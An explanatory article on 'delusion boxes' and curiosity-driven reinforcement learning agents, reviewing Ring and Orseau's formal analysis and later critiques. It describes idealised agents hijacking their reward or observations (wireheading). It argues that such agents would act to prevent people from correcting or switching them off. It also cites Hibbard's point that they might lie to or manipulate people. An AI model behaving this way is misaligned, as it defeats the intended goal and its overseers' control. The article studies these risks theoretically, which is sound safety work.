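# Delusion Boxes and Self-Generated Surprise in Curiosity-Driven Agents

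## What would it mean for a curious agent to deceive itself?

A curiosity-driven agent is a program that chooses its actions to seek observations that it did not expect or can learn from. Machine learning researchers build such agents because curiosity gives a program something to pursue when its surroundings offer little guidance. But a program rewarded for surprise may be able to produce the surprise itself, and its reward then no longer measures how much of the world it has explored. Ring and Orseau gave this problem a formal setting in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave several kinds of ideal agent a "delusion box", a mechanism for rewriting their own observations, and asked which of them would use it.

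Words like "curious", "surprised" and "belief" are technical terms here for quantities that a program calculates. The argument does not depend on whether the program has experiences.

### Agents, rewards and wireheading

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, the program is the agent and everything it interacts with is the environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set the interaction out as a game in turns. The agent picks an action, the environment answers with an observation and a number called the reward, and all of this joins a growing history on which the agent bases its next choice. A rule for choosing actions from histories is a policy. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected future reward,

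$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about a third of its face value. The formula has no term for what the designer had in mind. Whatever course of action makes $V$ largest is, by this standard, the right one.

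An agent's reward usually comes from a task, such as the score in a video game, and this works well when points come often. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration, the player has to cross rooms and pick up keys, and scores only after a long run of correct moves. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an agent which starts by moving more or less at random never reaches a reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

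A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own observations and predictions. Designers usually train the agent on a weighted sum of this reward and the task's reward, and either weight can be zero. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments on prediction error alone, without the task's reward. One version of the agent still scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks leaves patterns the agent has not seen before, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which it can predict well, so the agent keeps the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers are good at using new things to guide players towards points, but they also found games in which the curious agent did worse than random play.

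A reward of either kind stands in for something the designer cares about, and an agent may get the reward without achieving that goal. Wireheading is obtaining reward by taking control of the reward signal, or of the sensors that feed it, without doing what the designer meant to encourage. It is usually compared to Olds and Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats could stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could modify its sensors to report 1 whatever happens on the board.

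The chess program needs a steady signal of 1, which it can specify exactly. A steady signal is almost useless to a curious agent, which would predict it perfectly after a few steps. The curious agent needs observations it did not expect, and it is hard to see how it could arrange these for itself. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau argued that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would introduce.

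The argument is attractive, but it depends on the word "new", which can mean either unpredicted or informative. Someone who rolls a pair of dice arranges to see a number she cannot predict, even if she knows everything about the dice. Whether a curious agent can cheat therefore depends on what its reward measures and whether it can produce outcomes it does not foresee.

### Surprise, information gain and learning progress

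Before each observation the agent assigns probabilities to the things it may see. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what it then saw:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p(o \mid h, a)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $h$ the history and $a$ the action just taken. With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits. An observation with probability 1 carries no surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10 bits.

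Working out a probability for every possible camera image is awkward, so in deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) the network usually produces a single best guess $\hat{o}$, and the reward is the prediction error $\lVert o - \hat{o} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the guess and what arrived. If outcomes scatter around the guess in a bell curve of fixed width, this error equals $-\log p$, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Burda and colleagues use it on this assumption. Because the width is fixed, the model cannot represent some outcomes as inherently more scattered than others.

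Information gain requires an agent with explicit hypotheses. An ideal Bayesian agent keeps a list of possible environments, each with a weight $w_i$ for how probable it is. After every observation it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others, in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. Its remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the weights, $H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i$, which is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight and largest when all of them are equal. The reward is the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after it:

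$$\text{information gain} = H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})$$

Learning progress needs no list of hypotheses, only a model that improves and a measure of its error, called the loss:

$$\text{learning progress} = L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}$$

The old and new losses are the model's errors on the same data before and after learning. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the data are the agent's whole stored history and the loss is the number of bits needed to encode it, so the reward is the number of bits saved by better compression. Schmidhuber's designs have used all three rewards. He proposed prediction error in 1990, then switched to improvement in prediction in 1991 because an agent rewarded for prediction error will concentrate on whatever is noisy or too hard for it. A 1995 version measured the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an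 observation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases a new exploration method on learning progress.

A small example shows how the three differ. An urn holds four balls. The agent knows that either three are red and one is blue, or one is red and three are blue, and it gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. It draws a ball, sees that it is red, and puts it back.

Before the draw, the probability of red was ½·¾ + ½·¼ = ½, so the surprise is 1 bit. By Bayes' rule, the weight on "mostly red" rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the entropy of the weights falls from 1 bit to 0.811. The information gain is therefore 0.189 bits. With the new weights, the agent would have given red a probability of ¾·¾ + ¼·¼ = 0.625. Its loss on this ball, measured as surprise, would have been 0.678 bits instead of 1, so the learning progress is 0.322 bits.

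Now let the agent draw a red ball from another urn, one that it knows to hold two balls of each colour.

| Reward for drawing red | Urn with unknown contents | Urn known to be half red |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.189 bits | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0.322 bits | 0 |

Both urns have the same expected surprise at first, but the agent can learn only from the one whose contents it doesn't know. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for agents of this kind, expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true environment. In bits, the sum is 0.189 + 0.811 = 1 for the unknown urn and 0 + 1 = 1 for the half-red urn. As the agent keeps drawing from the unknown urn, it becomes nearly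 certain of the contents and the information gain per draw approaches zero, but surprise only falls to an average of 0.811 bits per draw and stays there.

Two details of measurement matter for later arguments. First, learning progress came out higher than information gain partly because the agent scored itself again on the same ball it had just learned from. On the next ball, it can expect to improve on its old forecast by only about 0.046 bits. Second, information gain can be negative if it is defined as a drop in entropy. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the urn is mostly red and then draws a blue ball. Its confidence falls to 75%, its entropy rises, and the reward is −0.342 bits, even though it has learned something. Many authors, including Elmoznino and colleagues, therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights have moved and is never negative. It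 gives +0.133 bits for the blue ball. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) note in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that expected information gain in this form equals the expected reduction in entropy, so the choice makes no difference on average. Before the draw, the expected reward is 0.070 bits under either definition.

### Altering observations, choosing noise, building novelty

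An agent that seeks the unexpected could alter its own observations. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets it do this before the observations reach it. The inner environment is the part of the world behind the box, where the unaltered observations come from. Everitt and Hutter compare altering observations this way to looking inside a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. While the box overwrites everything, the agent's observations do not depend on the inner environment, so the agent cannot learn about that environment by interpreting them, however cleverly. This is self-delusion in the strict sense. It does not require a false belief, because an agent that programmed the box may know that the milk is a picture.

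Pointing a camera at a television tuned to static differs from self-deception because the agent's sensors report the static accurately. But no learner can predict the static, and by watching it the agent gives up whatever it could have learned elsewhere. Viteri and colleagues make this loss precise with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection tells it whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display running, with digits and colours that follow a random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. Play gives more varied observations, but an agent that chooses it may never find out whether the alarm will ring, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. All the observations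 in play mode are genuine, but the digits and colours give no evidence about whether the alarm will ring.

The agent might also create a novelty source, which is anything it builds or triggers in order to have new observations, whether or not it can learn to predict them. Schmidhuber views this favourably, arguing that an agent that pursues compression progress will look for learnable regularities or create them, as composers do and as physicists do when they devise an experiment. Burda and colleagues describe a less favourable case, in which the agent is itself the source of randomness in its environment and can reward itself without making progress. In both cases the agent's sensors are accurate and it still observes the real world. It may even gain real knowledge if what it built has a structure to learn, but that knowledge is about its own construction, and its understanding of everything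 else does not improve in the meantime.

The term is not always used this strictly. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that one could well consider it self-delusion if an agent stared at a detuned television forever. One way to distinguish the cases is to ask whether the agent would have seen something different if the inner environment had been different. With the picture of milk it would not, but with the television it would, since the screen would have been dark if the set had been off. This is still true if the agent has a remote control, because the camera correctly reports what the screen shows even when the agent affects it. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as an agent that wheels the television right up against its own camera. It has chosen a noise source and also blocked its view of the room, and whether that counts as a delusion box depends on where one draws the line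 between sensor and world.

### Two meanings of "knowledge-seeking"

The name "knowledge-seeking agent" has been used for agents with two different rewards, surprise and information gain. The one Ring and Orseau introduced is rewarded for surprise. Its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent's prior beliefs assign to the whole history, so it does best when its history is as improbable as possible. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed the idea into a model of an agent that explores its world without a teacher. Later, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter) defined KL-KSA, an agent for worlds that contain chance. Its reward is information gain, and it is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

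The shared name made sense at first, because when every hypothesis is deterministic, the identity above has no noise term and expected surprise equals expected information gain. When hypotheses involve chance, the two differ, as they did for the urns. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore distinguish entropy-seeking agents, which pursue surprise, from information-seeking agents, which pursue information gain. But Aslanides and colleagues call both kinds knowledge-seeking, while *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) uses that term for information gain alone. "Surprise" is also used inconsistently, since Aubret and colleagues use it for information gain, and Schmidhuber denies that white noise is surprising at all. A claim that knowledge-seeking agents do not delude themselves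 could thus be about either reward, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other.

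## Which agents use the delusion box in Ring and Orseau's analysis?

Ring and Orseau compared four ideal agents and argued that three of them will make full use of the delusion box, while the fourth, the knowledge-seeker, will not. All four choose actions by the same rule and start with the same beliefs. They differ only in how they define utility, the quantity each tries to maximise, and in which future moments they take into account.

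### The model

The agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. No real computer could run them, but Ring and Orseau use them because only an agent of this kind is certain to find the best strategy. Its performance is therefore an upper limit on what any lesser agent could achieve.

In this model, an environment is a deterministic computer program $q$ that takes actions as input and outputs observations. The agent gives every possible program a prior weight $\rho(q)$. AIXI uses $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits, so simpler worlds get more weight. As the history $h$ grows, the agent eliminates programs that would have produced different observations. The total weight of the remaining programs is $\rho(h)$, the prior probability of the history. If the first observation eliminates programs that hold half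 the weight, $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/2.

The agent then looks ahead. It works out the value of an action from every observation that might follow, and the value of a history from its utility now plus the value of the best next action:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

Here $u$ is the utility function, and the horizon function $w$ sets how much weight each future moment gets when viewed from the present time $t$.

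With a delusion box in the world, each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The second part, $a^e_t$, is an ordinary act on the inner environment, such as turning a wheel. The first part, $d_t$, is a program for the box. The inner environment returns an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

If the inner environment returns a temperature of 12 degrees, the agent sees 22 when the box runs the program "add ten" and 20 when it runs "always 20". At first the box runs the identity program, which changes nothing. The inner environment does not receive $d_t$, so it cannot react to what the agent does with the box. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts and has to find this out. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to consider the box as probable as each argument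 requires.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Moments that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation, between 0 and 1 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
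| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the moment $m$ steps ahead |

The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once, and the value of reaching it halves with each time step, so the agent tries to reach it as soon as possible. The knowledge-seeker comes close to its maximum utility of zero by ruling out nearly all the hypotheses it began with.

### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeker receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace that number with 1, the maximum. Only doubt about whether the box exists could hold it back. Let $P$ be the probability that there is a box, and $r$ the average reward per step that the agent expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 1$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds that have no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P \cdot r + (1-P) \cdot 1$,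 which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P > P\,r + (1 - P) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P\,(2 - r) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that gets no reward by honest means ($r = 0$) uses the box once it thinks the box more likely than not to exist. The threshold rises to 2/3 at $r = 0.5$ and about 0.91 at $r = 0.9$. It stays below 1 for any $r$ below 1, so enough evidence that the box exists will always lead the agent to use it. The agent may switch sooner, because the derivation assumes the highest possible value for acting honestly. If the agent expects the same average $r$ in worlds without a box, acting honestly is worth only $r$, and the agent switches once $P$ exceeds $r$.

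This is Statement 1, and the idea behind it was not entirely new. LessWrong's wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Statement 2 extends the result to the goal-seeker. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, so it can program the box to display observations that meet the condition. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to see a certain sequence of three camera images. Delivering the parcel would produce them in ten steps, while the box can show them in three. Each step of delay halves the value, so using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ and delivering the parcel at most $2^{-10}$. The robot will therefore use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. A box that saves only one step has to be more than 50% probable, and one that saves no time offers no advantage.

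The box appeals to the prediction-seeker because it makes its observations easy to predict. Suppose that there are two possible observations at each step, that all the worlds with a box have a combined prior weight of 1/8, and that one of them, the true world, has a weight of $2^{-23}$. The agent always guesses the observation it thinks more probable, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. That weight can never fall below the true world's, so an agent that watches the inner environment makes at most 23 mistakes. If the agent instead programs the box to show only zeros from the start, and all the worlds with a box take the same instructions, then those worlds all predict zeros and none is eliminated. The remaining weight therefore cannot fall below 1/8, and the agent makes at most three mistakes.

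The two guarantees differ by only 20 mistakes, and an agent that had made all 23 could predict its deterministic world perfectly from then on. But the prediction-seeker's utility counts only correct guesses, so it gives up its view of the world to avoid a few wrong ones (Statement 3). In the MIRI interview, Orseau warned against confusing this aim with the search for knowledge. An agent that wanted only to be able to predict every possible future might jump into a trap where it could predict perfectly because it would see the same thing whatever it did.

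Psychologists and philosophers call a similar difficulty the dark room problem. Some theories hold that the brain's basic aim is to minimise surprise or prediction error. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, took up the obvious objection that people do not shut themselves in dark, silent rooms, where hardly anything unpredictable happens. Hunger would not explain this, because it is easy to predict in a dark room, as Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem*, following the philosopher Colin Klein. Friston's answer is that people expect not to live in dark rooms and so would be surprised to be in one. Lundh (2026), in a review of *Active Inference*, a book on Friston's theory, finds this convincing because surprise depends on an organism's model, and cave-dwelling animals have models that suit caves. Sun and Firestone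 worry that the answer explains too much, since one could account for any behaviour by adding a prediction that the person will behave that way.

Friston's answer, even if it holds for human beings, does not give Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent a reason to avoid the delusion box. That agent has a general prior over programs and no built-in expectation that its observations will vary, so a constant signal, which is easy to predict, serves its goal very well.

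Using the box affects the three agents differently. The reward-seeker can change only its reward signal and leave its other observations intact, so it still receives information about the world. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in information. The other two agents have to replace their observations, and so lose that information. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that only the first case is an exact analogue of the rats that stimulated their own brains, because an agent without a reward signal has nothing that corresponds to the wire. He still considers the box a natural way to extend the idea.

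### Why the knowledge-seeker looks outside

The argument for the knowledge-seeker is the reverse of the one for the prediction-seeker. Suppose again that the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/8 and the true world has a weight of $2^{-23}$. If the agent programs the box to display a signal of its own, every world with a box predicts that signal. The first few observations can still be informative, because they may rule out worlds without a box that predict something else. But $\rho(h)$ can never fall below 1/8 in this way, so the agent's utility can never rise above −1/8, however long or elaborate the signal is.

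The worlds with a box differ in what lies behind it. By observing the inner environment, the agent can eliminate these worlds until, in the best case, only the true one remains. Its utility then rises to $-2^{-23}$, or about −0.0000001. The signal the agent writes itself can yield 3 bits of surprise in total, while observing the inner environment can yield 23. Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

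The word "consistently" is needed because some uses of the box are compatible with the agent's aim. One is trying it out, which is how the agent learns that the box exists. Another is scrambling observations reversibly. Suppose the observations are red, green and blue, and the agent has the box swap red and blue. Every world that predicted red now predicts blue, and vice versa, so the same worlds survive as before and $\rho(h)$ does not change. The agent could run this program forever without hindering its aim, but a program that turned all three colours into red would hinder it greatly. The swap involves no delusion in the strict sense, because what the agent sees still depends on the inner environment.

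The horizon function leaves a gap that Statement 4 does not address and that is harder to excuse. The knowledge-seeker cares only about $\rho(h)$ at a moment $m$ steps ahead, and that moment moves one step later with every step the agent takes. If $m$ is 100 and 23 observations of the inner environment are enough to identify the true world, a plan to play with the box now and look outside later scores as well as a plan to look outside at once. The same is true at every later step. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order, so if the box comes first, the agent could put off looking forever while always intending to do it. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be something left to eliminate at every step, which would give the agent a reason not to delay, though possibly a very small one.

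The argument also requires that the agent can predict what the box will show. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this explicit by stating the result only for boxes that cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could happen to them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. The agent's action now has a third part, its proposed code for the next step, and its observation includes the code the environment actually returns. An agent can die in the sense that, once its code has changed, it may no longer pursue its original aim.

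For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is the original and 0 otherwise. According to their Statement 5, this agent will stop exploring in some environments, even though knowledge of its surroundings helps it avoid danger. For example, a world might have two actions, where action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that the world works like this, it will never choose action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful.

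In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau claim that a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves like this survival agent. They argue for it in a simplified case where the code can only be the original reward-seeker or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. They also assume the observation has enough room for both the altered reward and the true information from the inner environment. The original agent keeps the box set to a reward of 1, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the best actions for one are the best for the other.

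The result suggests that a wireheading agent is not necessarily harmless. The reward-seeker in Statement 6 has a full supply of reward and can still see what is going on around it, and its only remaining task is to protect this arrangement from anything that might end it.

The other two box-users face a conflict, because they have to watch for danger and the box hides the real environment from them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state where it can use the box undisturbed, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment. It might also give up on the box and pursue the real goal, if that is not too dangerous. For the prediction-seeker, they again consider a special case, in which the simpleton lets the inner environment's observations through unaltered. Losing its code would then expose the agent to a world it cannot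 predict, so it has a reason to survive. But it has to accept prediction errors to learn what threatens it, and Ring and Orseau think it may still find the box appealing.

The knowledge-seeker also needs to stay intact, because a simpleton learns nothing. But according to Statement 7, its aim does not reduce to survival. Ring and Orseau argue this using a similar agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If someone replaces this agent with a program that receives only zeros, the surprises stop, so it has to survive to be surprised. It also has to seek out surprises, because survival alone does not bring them. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeker more timid without changing its aim.

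None of these agents would deliberately change its own aim. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Ring and Orseau's modifiable agents meet both conditions, since their value formula accounts for what the future code would do and scores the outcome by the original $u$. This does not stop a reward-seeker from using the delusion box, because the box already satisfies the utility function that the agent preserves.

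### How far the results go

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" and avoid the words "theorem" and "proof". Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments for the first three statements look formal but are not complete proofs. The definitions also show signs of haste. The general model requires utilities between 0 and 1, and $-\rho(h)$ does not meet this requirement, though adding 1 to it would fix the problem without affecting any choice.

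Statement 1 needs the least correction. Its inequality follows in a few lines, and the main assumption is that the agent has explored enough to discover the box. A reward-seeker, like the survival agent in Statement 5, may stop exploring too early to do so. Later theorists have treated the conclusion as established. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites it for the claim that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward and so cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks.

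Statement 4 has weaker support. It describes an agent that already knows which world it is in and chooses its actions accordingly, but whose utility still depends on eliminating hypotheses from the original prior, even though it already knows which ones are false. Ring and Orseau use it to predict what the learning agent will do, since they expect the two to behave similarly in the long run. In the MIRI interview, Orseau cited his 2011 paper for a proof of convergence and said that the agent works only in deterministic environments.

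The step from the knowing agent to the learning one matters because, when results are uncertain, minimising $\rho(h)$ is not quite the same as maximising expected surprise, even in a world without chance. Suppose that a learning agent can choose between two experiments. The first has eight equally likely results. The second has one result with a probability of 1/2 and about four million others with a probability of $2^{-23}$ each. The expected surprise is 3 bits for the first experiment and 12 for the second. But the expected value of $\rho(h)$ is 1/8 for the first and about 1/4 for the second, so Ring and Orseau's agent prefers the first. It would rather be sure of eliminating a moderate number of hypotheses than take an even chance of eliminating nearly all of them. This preference does not give it a reason to watch a signal it has written itself.

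The knowledge-seeker may also not be the only kind of agent that avoids the delusion box. Ring and Orseau write that the other agents are not inherently interested in the environment, only in "some inner value". That is true of the other three they examined, whose utility functions depend only on observations. Hibbard's 2012 paper proposes a fifth kind, whose utility depends on the state of the world as the agent's learned model represents it. In his first example, the world consists of three on-off variables that mostly run through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever it correctly states the value of the third. It can also overwrite the two it sees, which amounts to a delusion box. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the agent is right 99% of the time if it leaves its observations alone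 and 50% of the time if it overwrites them, so it leaves them alone.

Hibbard admits that he offers examples but no general proof. His agent also needs a designer who can describe the relevant part of the world well enough for the agent to find it in its model. The agent keeps observing only because the world is partly random; in a deterministic world, it would no longer need observations once its model was accurate. Still, the example shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid the box without being a knowledge-seeker, if it needs accurate observations for some purpose.

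Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent like the knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad, human-like abilities, because it "succumbs least easily to the allure of the delusion box". They reason that the real world offers many opportunities for self-deception and that this agent keeps doing what it was designed to do.

Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas people will want to build agents for many purposes. He also argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the knowledge-seeker could still take harmful actions its designers never intended. An agent will spy on people, lie to them or manipulate them if this increases its utility, and $-\rho(h)$ has no term for anyone's welfare. An experiment that injures someone therefore has the same utility as a harmless one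 that eliminates the same hypotheses. In Ring and Orseau's own analysis of mortality, the knowledge-seeker has to prevent the environment from modifying it in order to keep learning, and the environment includes any people who might want to correct it or switch it off.

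## Can a box surprise the agent that programs it?

The argument that the knowledge-seeker avoids the delusion box works only if every world with a box would produce the same signal once the agent has programmed the box. Ring and Orseau's definitions guarantee this. Their box is a function, so the same input always gives the same output. The agent's history always includes the program, and an agent with unlimited computing power can work out what the program will do.

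These definitions support a slightly more general conclusion than Statement 4, although Ring and Orseau do not draw it. Suppose the agent knows exactly how the box works and wants as much surprise as possible over some number of steps. Anything it sees through the box, it could also compute from the unaltered observation. It can therefore replace any plan that uses the box with one that leaves the box alone, runs the same program internally and takes the same actions in the inner environment. The unaltered observations determine the altered ones, so their expected surprise $H$ is at least as large:

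$$H\big(d(o^e)\big) \le H(o^e)$$

If a thermometer is equally likely to read 12, 13, 14 or 15 degrees, its reading carries 2 bits. The program "add ten" preserves both bits, a program that reports only whether the reading is above 13 leaves one, and "always 20" leaves none. No deterministic program can turn the 2 bits into 3. This limit holds even if the inner environment is noisy, but not if the box has its own source of randomness or the agent cannot work out what its program will do.

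### A box with a source of randomness

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard attaches two conditions to Ring and Orseau's result. The box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent must be unable to predict the environment. Even then, he says only that the agent may choose the environment's observations over its own. The first condition matters more, because a box that violates it can be better for the agent than anything outside. The second matters because an environment the agent can fully predict is no more surprising than a predictable box.

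Suppose the agent sees one of 256 symbols at each step. It programs the box to pick each symbol with probability 1/256, using a radioactive decay detector inside the box. The surprise is $-\log_2(1/256) = 8$ bits at every step, for as long as the agent watches. An unexplored tile that is equally likely to be wall or floor gives 1 bit the first time the agent looks at it and nothing after that. A hundred such tiles give 100 bits in total, which the box exceeds in 13 steps.

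The agent would go straight to the screen rather than explore the tiles first. If it is maximising surprise over a fixed number of steps, each step spent on a tile yields 1 bit instead of the 8 it could have had from the screen. It might leave a weaker noise source, such as a screen that shows coin flips, for an experiment with many possible results. But with 256 possible observations, no source can have an expected surprise above $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits, and a source reaches that limit only if all the observations are equally probable. The box that Hibbard rules out therefore already provides the maximum expected surprise, so the agent has nothing to gain by looking elsewhere.

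A weaker random box would eventually be enough too. If it shows one symbol 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its expected surprise is only 0.469 bits per step. But a deterministic inner environment can produce only a limited amount of surprise in total, so once the agent has used up most of it, even this box is the better source.

Watching the random box is self-delusion in the strict sense, because the box's symbols do not depend on the inner environment. Orseau's argument that an agent already knows whatever it would introduce fails here, because the agent knows the program but not the symbols the program will produce.

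### Why the agent counts noise as knowledge

Ring and Orseau's agent cannot recognise the screen as random, because all its hypotheses are deterministic programs. It has a huge number of these programs, but each predicts one particular sequence, and none of them assigns equal probability to every symbol.

Suppose a screen shows random bits, and the programs not yet ruled out divide their weight equally among the eight possible sequences for the next three bits. If the first bit is 1, it eliminates the programs that predicted 0, which hold half of the weight. The second and third bits each eliminate half of what remains. The surviving programs agree about these three bits but disagree about the fourth, so the process continues. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains how hypotheses that involve chance differ: an unexpected observation immediately falsifies a deterministic environment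 but only makes a stochastic one less probable.

By its own measure, the agent learns something from every bit. It has ruled out many programs, but it predicts the next bit no better than it did at the start. It will never run out of hypotheses, because there is always a program that lists the bits so far and then continues arbitrarily.

The argument for Statement 4 fails here because it relied on all the worlds with a box predicting the same signal, which made their combined weight, 1/8 in the earlier example, a lower bound on $\rho(h)$. When the box is random, the programs that describe it differ in their predictions of every symbol, and each symbol eliminates most of them. If they divide their weight evenly among the 256 symbols each time, three symbols produce 24 bits of surprise, more than the 23 bits that the inner environment could produce in that example.

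Ring and Orseau likewise note that under AIXI's prior, which favours short programs, the agent tries to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random sequence usually has no description much shorter than itself, so watching noise is a very effective way to increase Kolmogorov complexity.

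Giving the agent hypotheses that involve chance would correct its beliefs but leave its incentive in place. It could learn that the screen is random, but it would still assign each symbol a probability of 1/256 and receive 8 bits of surprise from each. Rewarding information gain instead of surprise would not help on its own either. For an agent with only deterministic hypotheses, expected information gain equals expected surprise, so it would value the noise just as highly.

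### Square, Shannon and Orseau's theorem

Aslanides and colleagues distinguish two entropy-seeking agents, which they call Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA. If $p$ is the probability that the agent gave to what it observed, their utilities are

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -p, \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 p$$

Ring and Orseau's agent is of the Square type, with $p$ as the probability of the whole history. The types are named after their expected utilities, which are $-\sum p^2$ for Square and the Shannon entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, for Shannon.

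| Observation | Probability | Square utility | Shannon utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from a predictable box | 1 | −1 | 0 bits |
| First look at the tile | 1/2 | −0.5 | 1 bit |
| Symbol on the random screen | 1/256 | −0.004 | 8 bits |
| One-in-a-million event | 1/1,000,000 | −0.000001 | 19.9 bits |

Both agents prefer less probable observations, but the Square agent gains little from very rare ones. Going from the random screen to the one-in-a-million event raises its utility by less than 0.004, while the Shannon agent gains almost 12 bits. Shannon utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides and colleagues have to choose a bound arbitrarily when they plan for the Shannon agent with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible futures. Neither formula protects the agent from noise, because for a given number of possible observations, both expected utilities are highest when every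 observation is equally probable.

In deterministic worlds, these agents come with a strong guarantee. Orseau's 2011 paper proves that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the property for a policy $\pi$ and a class of environments. In every environment $\mu$ of the class, with probability 1,

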